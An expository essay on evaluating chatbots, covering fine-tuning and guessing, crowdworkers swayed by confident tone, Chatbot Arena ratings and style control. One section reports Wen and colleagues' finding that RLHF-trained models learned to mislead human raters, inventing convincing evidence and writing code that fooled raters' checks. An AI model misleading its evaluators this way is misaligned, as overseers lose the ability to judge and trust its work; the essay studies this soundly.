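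Becker, Kemmler and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on guessing in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026). They took about 3,500 requests with human-written answers from a public dataset and split the answers into single claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted the claim as known if at least two of the questions produced a correct answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. About 79 percent of the claims passed, so the model could not reliably recall roughly a fifth of the facts in ordinary training answers.

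The researchers then built three training sets from the same requests, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in the share of factual claims that were within the base model's knowledge. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
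|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but largely because the model refused to write many of them. It made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 from the 50 percent model, a drop of more than 60 percent. It also made 37 percent fewer supported claims.

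Refusals increased even though all three training sets contained the same number of them. The model probably learned a consistent rule from the fully known set, to answer when it knows and refuse when it doesn't, whereas the other sets also trained it to answer questions that it could not have answered. The set with half unknown claims did about as much damage as the set with only unknown claims, which suggests that a moderate share is enough to keep the model from learning the rule.

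The experiment used one small model, and the answers in the 0 percent set contained fewer claims than those in the 100 percent set. Other studies support its result, though. According to Becker and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on unknown facts increases false answers to short questions, and other groups have since found similar effects in longer text.

In a separate test with questions about invented concepts, a model trained on answers stripped of unknown claims refused 66 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 44 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. Using more data did not help by itself. When the same base model was fine-tuned on a much larger public mixture, only 34 percent of its biographical claims were supported. Later stages of training seem to help more. For the 7B version of Olmo 3, the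 share of supported claims rose from 31 percent after fine-tuning to 52 percent after training on preferences and then reinforcement learning, again with many more refusals.

Guessing could help explain why Vicuna's biographies contained so many unsupported statements, but it is a poor explanation for the Berkeley models' lower scores on Natural Questions, which scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. Becker and colleagues cite a competing explanation from Kaplan and colleagues (2026), that fine-tuning interferes with facts the model had already stored. Such forgetting would lower a Natural Questions score, as would the difficulty giving short answers that the Berkeley team suspected.

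## Whether raters were swayed by style

Guessing and forgetting may explain why imitation models got facts wrong, but not why crowdworkers rated their answers so highly. The workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, yet the model was much weaker on the tests. Its answers resembled ChatGPT's in tone, length and layout. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that this resemblance had won the workers over, and that people without expertise or much time had missed the errors.

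The team words this claim more cautiously in the abstract, where the models' differences from ChatGPT "may slip past human raters", than in the section on style. There, they write that the models do well with raters because they mimic ChatGPT, and that confident answers easily deceive workers. The team never changed the style of an answer while keeping its content, so their conclusion depends on how well they can rule out other explanations.

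### Everyday requests and test questions

The workers rated answers to 255 prompts of the kind that people send to chatbots, while the tests consisted of trivia, exam questions, programming problems and sums. The team did not report which answers to the 255 prompts were correct, so its results can't show that a worker ever preferred a wrong answer to a right one. It also did not report how the workers rated the paper's one worked example of a bad answer, which was about actor-critic methods.

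Many of the 255 prompts may not have required much knowledge. Of the 50 ShareGPT requests that the team had sorted by hand, about half asked for writing, ideas, conversation, a summary or a rewrite, and only 16 percent were general questions. If the rated prompts were similar, about three-quarters of those left after removing code and foreign languages were requests that a model could handle well without knowing as much as ChatGPT. For a request such as a wedding speech, a worker could correctly have rated the two responses as a tie.

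Leaving out code also helped the imitation models, since code was one of the areas where the gap was widest. In the Tülu study, ChatGPT solved more than four times as many HumanEval problems in one attempt as LLaMA-13B trained on ShareGPT. If code had made up a little under a fifth of the rated prompts, as it did of the English ShareGPT requests, and competent programmers had rated the imitation model equal or better on 20 percent of those, the overall rate would have fallen from 70 to about 61 percent. The 20 percent is a guess, but the estimate suggests that the missing prompts explain only part of the result.

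Some of the conflict between ratings and tests could therefore exist even if the raters made no mistakes, but they probably made some. On biographies, a fairly ordinary request, Vicuna 7B made nearly twice as many unsupported statements as ChatGPT, so some of the raters must have read confident answers with errors in them.

### Missing an error and liking a style

The Berkeley explanation combines two claims: that workers overlooked errors, and that polished style made them do so. Overlooked errors alone would be enough to inflate the ratings. Let $e$ be the share of prompts on which the imitation model makes a serious error and ChatGPT doesn't, and let $d$ be the share of those errors that workers notice. If they always choose ChatGPT when they notice one, ChatGPT wins at least $ed$ of the comparisons. With an equal-or-better rate of $E = 0.7$,

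$$ed \leq 1 - E = 0.3.$$

If workers noticed every serious error, the imitation model made such errors on at most 30 percent of the prompts. If they noticed fewer than 30 percent of the errors, the model could have made serious errors on every prompt and still received the same ratings.

Majority voting doesn't help when errors are hard to spot. If each of three workers independently has a 20 percent chance of noticing an error, at least two of them will notice it only about 10 percent of the time, so the vote will usually depend on something other than the error.

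When raters rarely catch errors, a high rating is weak evidence of accuracy, even if they have no preference for any style. If style also swayed the raters, they would have rated the same wrong answer lower in hesitant or untidy prose.

### Tone and layout as the training data grew

The Berkeley results, though only a rough test, fit an effect of tone on the workers' ratings better than an effect of layout. As the team added imitation data, the models kept using more lists, but the ratings levelled off. Authoritative tone had already reached its maximum at 20 million tokens. If lists had strongly attracted the workers, the ratings should have kept rising too.

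This is not strong evidence. The difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 4 points, so a modest effect of layout could go undetected. The ability to stay on task probably also levelled off early, since LIMA learned to behave like an assistant from only a thousand examples. The plateau therefore doesn't show whether raters were rewarding models for doing what they asked, which they have good reason to do, or for confident prose.

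Style alone also can't easily explain why the ratings rose with the size of the base model. The larger models may have imitated ChatGPT's style better, but the team didn't report style separately for each size.

The same problem arises in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses votes from a French site for comparing chatbots. Models with better-formatted answers tended to win more votes. Formatting may have swayed the voters, or stronger models may organise their answers better. The study concludes that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed can separate these explanations.

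Few such experiments have tested the effect of layout on human raters, and Soumik's comparison of markdown with plain prose had only two annotators. The evidence on tone is better.

### Assertive and hesitant answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to the experiment that the Berkeley team didn't run. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Two others were to use simple language and to use complex language.

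Workers on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, provided about 7,200 sets of ratings for 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group, instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained certain kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 answers for each type of error and treated their own labels as the expert standard. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers where the model refused the request.

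| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found the fewest in the cautious answers and about twice as many in the authoritative ones. The crowd's figures differed little between simple and complex language, so confidence seems to have swayed raters more than vocabulary did.

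The crowd also missed most errors when the model had no special instruction about tone. It marked errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate, and some of those may not have been real. If the Berkeley workers did no better, the inequality above puts no limit on the imitation model's error rate. The median worker in Hosking's crowd spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, since Hosking and his co-authors paid £0.60 per pair and that worker earned more than £13 an hour. This gives an idea of how carefully the crowd checked.

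The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers checked 300 answers across five instructions, so each of their figures comes from about 60 answers. The difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent is less than two standard errors and may be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. More importantly, the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. But changes in content can't easily explain why the crowd found fewer errors where the researchers found more.

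Hosking and colleagues also measured how much errors affect an overall score. In an earlier round with 900 answers, one group of workers scored quality and a separate group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. This setup is closer to what the Berkeley workers did, since they judged "overall subjective quality" and didn't have to look for errors.

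Workers' general impressions of an answer also affected the errors they reported. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A good impression may similarly make workers overlook errors.

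Workers who had checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. The researchers attribute this to priming, though part of the effect may come from workers keeping their own two ratings consistent. Priming is still one possible reason why Koala's raters, who had to consider correctness, were less generous in April 2023 than the Berkeley team's raters were in May.

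Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality (0.68). As with formatting, this could mean that assertive answers please people or that good answers sound assertive.

### Confidence and length with a fixed answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept the model's answer the same and changed only the explanation. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the chance that it was correct. The questions were multiple-choice items from MMLU or short trivia questions. The explanations varied in how much confidence they expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in length (long, short or absent). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

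People gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, was over 100 for each step up in confidence. This means the data were more than 100 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Long explanations also led to higher estimates than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25.

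The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. In a separate group of 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations, it was about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

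People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability. Almost all of the Berkeley models' answers sounded authoritative, whether or not the model had the relevant knowledge, so raters couldn't use the wording in this way.

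*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports a September 2026 experiment that separates the effect of tone from the effect of being able to check. It used a puzzle task in which a "helper" who can't see the board tells a "worker" where to put the pieces. The researchers showed 210 people the history of such an exchange and the worker's latest message, and asked how likely it was that the worker had placed the piece correctly. Each group of 42 people saw one kind of message. In the tasks that the study drew on, the worker had placed only 36 percent of the pieces correctly.

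| Condition | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Rating of correct placements minus rating of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Detailed message | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 83.3 | 26.6 |
| Self-hedged message (exploratory) | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

With a generic message, people trusted wrong placements as much as correct ones. Hedging lowered their trust by about 20 points and helped them tell the two apart. But seeing the board helped just as much, even though the worker still sounded confident. A confident tone apparently misleads people mainly when they have nothing else to judge by, as when a crowdworker reads about an unfamiliar subject.

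Extra detail made people more sceptical here, while longer explanations made Steyvers's participants more trusting, perhaps because people here could compare a detailed message with the helper's instruction, while most of Steyvers's participants could not check an explanation of a physics exam question. The self-hedged messages sounded just as uncertain as the hedged ones but were far less useful, which suggests that expressions of doubt help only if they appear in the right places.

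*Confirmation bias* (2025) looked at arguments as well as tone. People first answered questions alone and were right 55 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. They then answered with help from a model that was right 75 percent of the time, and only one of the two groups saw the model's arguments. That group's final probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group.

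People in the experiment moved about half as far towards the model's guess when it was wrong as when it was right. The average shift would take someone who began undecided to 69 percent confidence in a wrong guess and 82 percent in a correct one. The researchers had also expected arguments to make wrong guesses in particular more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The arguments made people's confidence less accurate, though the experiment doesn't show exactly how.

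### Training on human approval

The imitation models copied a style that came from OpenAI's training on human rankings. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how it affects wrong answers.

The researchers used two tasks with answers they could verify. A model either read a long text, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 people from the freelance platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. For the programming task, they recruited 10 students of computing or electronics. Raters had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, could run the code, and earned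 more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, produced by the models before and after preference training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, which are trained to predict human judgements. One was trained on ratings of similar arguments, and the other on general chatbot votes. The last two columns cover only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

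| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the models were right. With one of the two rewards, raters on the reading task did worse than chance. The decline affected 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the setting, and they spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others.

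This evidence about style needs careful interpretation because the content of the answers changed too. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. One wrong program written after training passed 27 percent of the official tests, compared with 58 percent for the version written before training, but it passed every test that the human rater thought of. Raters who approved it did so because their checks were inadequate, not because of a confident tone.

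The Berkeley models had no such training, so Wen's percentages don't apply to them directly. The models may have picked up persuasive habits from ChatGPT's answers, but copying doesn't ensure the same consistency. The actor-critic answer, for instance, contradicted itself on whether the actor and the policy were the same thing.

Wen and colleagues also found that people tended to make the same mistakes. On the programming task, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the truth (0.49). Agreement among raters, or between raters and GPT-4, is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right.

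### Whether more time would help

The Berkeley team thought that "significant time investments" might have revealed the errors. That is plausible for Wen's reading task, because the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, and the raters used all the time they had. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit. But Wen and co-authors did not vary the limit, so they couldn't measure how much of the error it caused.

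More time alone may not make raters more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.1. Among people who saw just the model's explanation, it was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to do worse. This doesn't show that the extra time caused mistakes, because people chose how long to spend and may have spent longer on claims that confused them. People who saw supporting material were also overconfident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

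How raters use their time probably matters more. They can settle whether a claim is true by looking it up, but they learn little from rereading a fluent explanation. In a related method, other researchers plant known errors in answers and check whether raters mark them down.

### Harder prompts and expert raters

Gudibande and colleagues recommended two changes to human evaluation: recruiting experts in the subject and collecting very difficult prompts. The two depend on each other. Harder prompts make a weak model fail more often, which raises $e$ in the inequality above, but they also make its failures harder to notice, which lowers $d$. With the same crowdworkers, harder prompts could therefore raise or lower the weaker model's ratings. The team had already removed the coding prompts because its workers couldn't judge them.

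In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients without medical training rated replies by physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. They noticed a difference on the harder requests, which called for medical decisions. They found 49 percent of the chatbot's replies to these requests untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7 percent of the physicians' replies. For messages that called for general education, the figures were 22 percent for the chatbot and 23 percent for the physicians.

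This supports the idea that easy requests can hide a real gap. A crowd that had rated only the educational replies would have called the two sources equal, and might have been right about those replies. The patients may not have spotted medical errors in the harder replies, though. They rated 35 percent of the chatbot's replies on decisions as incomplete or only slightly complete, compared with 12 percent of the physicians', and a reader can notice that an answer is vague or incomplete without knowing the right one.

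In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a large online sample of lay raters scored chatbot replies to patients' questions higher than physicians' replies for quality, empathy and trust. The chatbot's replies were more structured, gave more encouragement and seemed less hurried. People also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed came from a physician, regardless of who wrote them. The Berkeley team avoided that problem by hiding the models' names, but its raters could still notice the replies' structure and tone.

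Preferring such replies can be reasonable. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of this research, reports that chatbot answers were often longer and more complete, with occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. One study it covers, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), used 100 health questions from five medical specialties. Physicians marked a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. Raters can reasonably prefer a chatbot's answers on average even when a few are dangerous, which is one reason to have experts check for errors separately.

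Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy. Wen's programming students approved 30 percent of the wrong programs even before the model had preference training. Hosking and his co-authors were not specialists in the subjects of the answers they checked, but they found about five times as many factual errors as the crowd did. Care and a clear task may matter as much as expertise.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, provides the most direct comparison of experts and beginners. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged the same 70 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and physicians.

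| Evaluator | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found factual errors in ChatGPT's answers | Found factual errors in the physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The three evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answers were better, but much less on which contained errors. The expert found the most errors in both sets, though the advanced evaluator found fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. Because there was only one evaluator at each level, these differences may reflect individual habits as much as training.

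The beginner reached nearly the same verdicts as the expert, but this is weaker evidence against the need for experts than it seems, because their comparison was easier than the one in Berkeley. Both also rated the physicians' language higher than ChatGPT's, so a judge who looked only at the writing would have tended to pick the more accurate source. The Berkeley workers were comparing two models that wrote in almost the same style, so they had to find the difference in the content.

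## Votes by users of public leaderboards

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, whereas the Berkeley workers judged answers to requests that other people had written. The visitors may therefore know more about the subject and care more about the answer. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues introduced the site in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, about a week after it opened. They belonged to LMSYS, the group that had built Vicuna.

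A visitor types a message and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then vote that one model is better, that the two are tied or, since 29 April 2023, that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors may also ask about code or write in any language, both of which the Berkeley team had excluded. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes.

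### From votes to win rates

LMSYS first turned the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a battle:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64 percent of their battles. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent. Ratings are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Vicuna's rating, for example, fell from 1169 to 1083 in the week after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude joined, because it was now losing to stronger opponents.

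Elo updates the ratings after every battle, so recent results count for more. That makes sense for chess players, whose form changes, but not for a model whose weights stay the same. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from December, the group switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. It gives each model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

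$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying each strength $\beta$ by about 174 converts it to Elo rating points, because this method uses the same curve as Elo in different units. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the predicted "win rate" is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

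### Vicuna, Koala and Alpaca against ChatGPT

ChatGPT, listed as GPT-3.5-turbo, first appeared in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), which used 13,000 votes. The later columns come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), which used 27,000 votes, and *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which used 42,000.

| Model | 8 May | 22 May | 19 June | Points behind ChatGPT in June | Expected score against ChatGPT in June |
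|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1155 | 1143 | 1130 | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 1083 | 1054 | 1061 | 69 | 40% |
| Koala-13B | 1022 | 980 | 992 | 138 | 31% |
| Alpaca-13B | 904 | 937 | 930 | 200 | 24% |
| LLaMA-13B | 826 | 854 | 826 | 304 | 15% |

These figures look much worse for the imitation models than the crowdworkers' ratings did, partly because the two measures treat ties differently. An equal-or-better rate counts a tie as a full success, while an expected score counts it as half, so adding half the share of ties to the expected score gives the equal-or-better rate. Tang and colleagues found that 30 to 40 percent of Arena votes were ties. If that held for battles between Koala and ChatGPT, Koala's expected score of 31 percent corresponds to an equal-or-better rate of 46 to 51 percent. Geng and colleagues' crowdworkers had given Koala an equal-or-better rate of a little over half,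 so the two groups may hardly have disagreed. On the same assumption, though, Koala won only 11 to 16 percent of the battles outright and lost about half.

The later Berkeley result is harder to reconcile with the Arena ratings. The team's best model is not in these tables, but Vicuna-13B is a reasonable substitute because its base model and training data are similar. Vicuna's expected score against ChatGPT corresponds to an equal-or-better rate of 55 to 60 percent, at least 10 percentage points below the 70 percent that the paid workers gave the Berkeley model. With the same share of ties, a rate of 70 percent would put a model level with ChatGPT or up to 35 rating points ahead, whereas Vicuna was 69 rating points behind. Arena users therefore seem to have noticed more of the gap than the workers did, though their questions about code and in other languages may explain some of the difference.

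The ratings may still understate how often Vicuna lost to ChatGPT directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. When two answers are nearly alike, people have to choose based on the few details that differ. The effect was related to how similar the models' wording and formatting were, and imitation training had made Vicuna's answers similar to ChatGPT's. However, the study compared models from the same developer, so applying its finding to imitation models is an extrapolation.

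#### Votes and test scores

The June leaderboard also lists MMLU scores and GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench. With LLaMA-13B as the starting point and ChatGPT as the target, the three measures give these shares of the gap closed:

| Model | Arena votes | MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 22% |
| Koala-13B | 55% | 51% | −10% |
| Alpaca-13B | 34% | 36% | 5% |

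Users' ratings agreed closely with GPT-4's, and both showed far more progress than MMLU scores did. Koala scored lower than plain LLaMA on MMLU, yet users rated it 166 points higher. Much of that gain was deserved, because a base model often fails to answer the request at all. But a model could close most of the gap with ChatGPT in users' votes while closing little of it in academic knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues found the same pattern with paid workers.

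The larger Vicuna-33B came closer still. In December 2023, it was 19 points behind the June version of ChatGPT, which gave it an expected score of 47 percent against that model. In the June table, its MMLU score was 59.2, compared with ChatGPT's 70.0.

LMSYS was aware of the problem. On 10 May 2023 it noted that many questions were easy enough for Vicuna to match GPT-4. On 25 May, the day the Berkeley paper appeared, it wrote that casual users were more likely to punish a refusal than a subtle error. It roughly estimated that refusals accounted for almost a third of the losses of Google's PaLM 2 to models outside the top four. LMSYS also said that ordinary users struggled to judge answers to difficult questions, and that it was planning a tournament with questions and judges from the relevant fields.

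Perhaps early users were easily impressed because chatbots were new. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that users judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Returning voters, tracked by an identifier based on network address, also became harsher over time.

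But when users voted for one model or the other, they chose the stronger one equally often throughout 2024, even though they had become harder to please. More experience with chatbots would therefore probably not have widened the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT much, although the comparison is less certain for 2023, when there were fewer votes.

### Style control

Doubts about the votes grew in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in the model's battles with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini tended to use lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests.

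In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a correction based on the one that Dubois and colleagues had developed for model judges. It adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry equation:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

The four features $k$ are an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens, but very little when it has 500. The weight $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and the corrected leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

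Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 28 percent higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 43 rating points. The same increase in lists was equivalent to about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

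| Model | Overall rank before | After | Rank on hard prompts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Several models can share a rank, and ranks change easily when ratings are close. Still, both small models near the top fell sharply, while Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model, rose by six or seven places. The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT was first in both rankings.

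#### What the correction leaves out

Like the length correction for model judges, style control can't detect errors. If a false answer matches a true one in length and formatting, every $z_k$ is zero and the false answer gets full credit for a win. Because the Berkeley team's imitation models copied the length of ChatGPT's answers and their use of lists, style control would probably have barely changed the models' ratings relative to ChatGPT's, even if their tone had won them votes.

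In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to sentiment, which it rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Sentiment is closer to tone, but an answer with neutral sentiment can still sound overconfident. Truth is harder to add because nobody can measure it from the text alone.

Style control can also take away deserved credit. In LMSYS's example, written-out reasoning makes an answer longer but may also make it more accurate.

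*What Wins a Vote?* tested style control against benchmark results, using votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The comparison with benchmarks gave no sign that style control improved the ranking. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and adding controls for length and language lowered it to 0.64. Controlling for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks.

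Controlling for formatting made no statistically clear difference, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models. But if the raw ranking had mostly reflected formatting rather than ability, controlling for formatting should have brought it closer to the benchmarks. In this set of models, strong models may format their answers more. In the imitation models of 2023, by contrast, formatting improved without a matching gain in ability.

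The association between bold type and votes was also weaker in longer conversations. One standard deviation more bold type was associated with 30 percent higher odds of winning after a single message, but only 7 percent higher odds after several. People who keep talking to a model may learn more about it than they could from its layout, but they may also ask different questions or read more carefully from the start.

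Arena has kept adjusting the method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena returned the ranking of models with web search to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it started counting votes from battles that began in the middle of ordinary chats. Those votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the equation for each bias. Adding a term works well for a bias that someone has noticed and can measure.

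### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that appeared to rank second on LMArena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction. He had missed that Meta's announcement credited the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

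LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

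Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. If the two versions had much the same knowledge, visible formatting explained only a small part of the 30-place gap between them, and the rest came from other qualities that voters liked. Some of those may have been real improvements, such as following requests more closely, but they can't be distinguished from charm by the votes alone.

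Ranks also exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly equal scores. According to Chen and colleagues, Singh and colleagues showed in 2025 that Arena rankings are sensitive to which models the site samples and how. The released Maverick was fairly capable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models on Epoch's capabilities index at the time of release. That list differs from LMArena's, but the contrast suggests that the tuning for chat affected votes more than it affected benchmark scores.

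### Expert prompts and checked facts

Gudibande and colleagues had recommended harder prompts and expert raters. LMSYS took up the first idea in May 2024 by adding a category of hard prompts to Chatbot Arena, selected by seven criteria that included domain knowledge, complexity and the need for technical accuracy (*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The category grew to include about a third of all prompts. In November 2025 the site added Arena Expert, which includes only the 5.5 percent of prompts with the greatest depth of reasoning and specificity.

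The new category of expert prompts separates some models that users rate about equally in general. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which used December 2025 data with style control on, Claude Opus 4.5 had a general rating of 1460 and Grok 4.1 had 1465. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 and Grok had 1440, which raised Opus's expected score against Grok from 49 to 65 percent. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was rated 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than in general, depending on the version.

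This supports the Berkeley team's suspicion that differences in ability don't show up on ordinary requests. The evidence on expert judgment is weaker, because Arena selects the prompts and infers from them that their writers are experts. Someone may ask a specialist question because they don't know the answer.

*Search Arena* (2025) compared users' votes with expert judgments on 100 pairs of answers from models with web search. Excluding ties, three expert annotators agreed with the votes 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers treated the preferred answer as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one.

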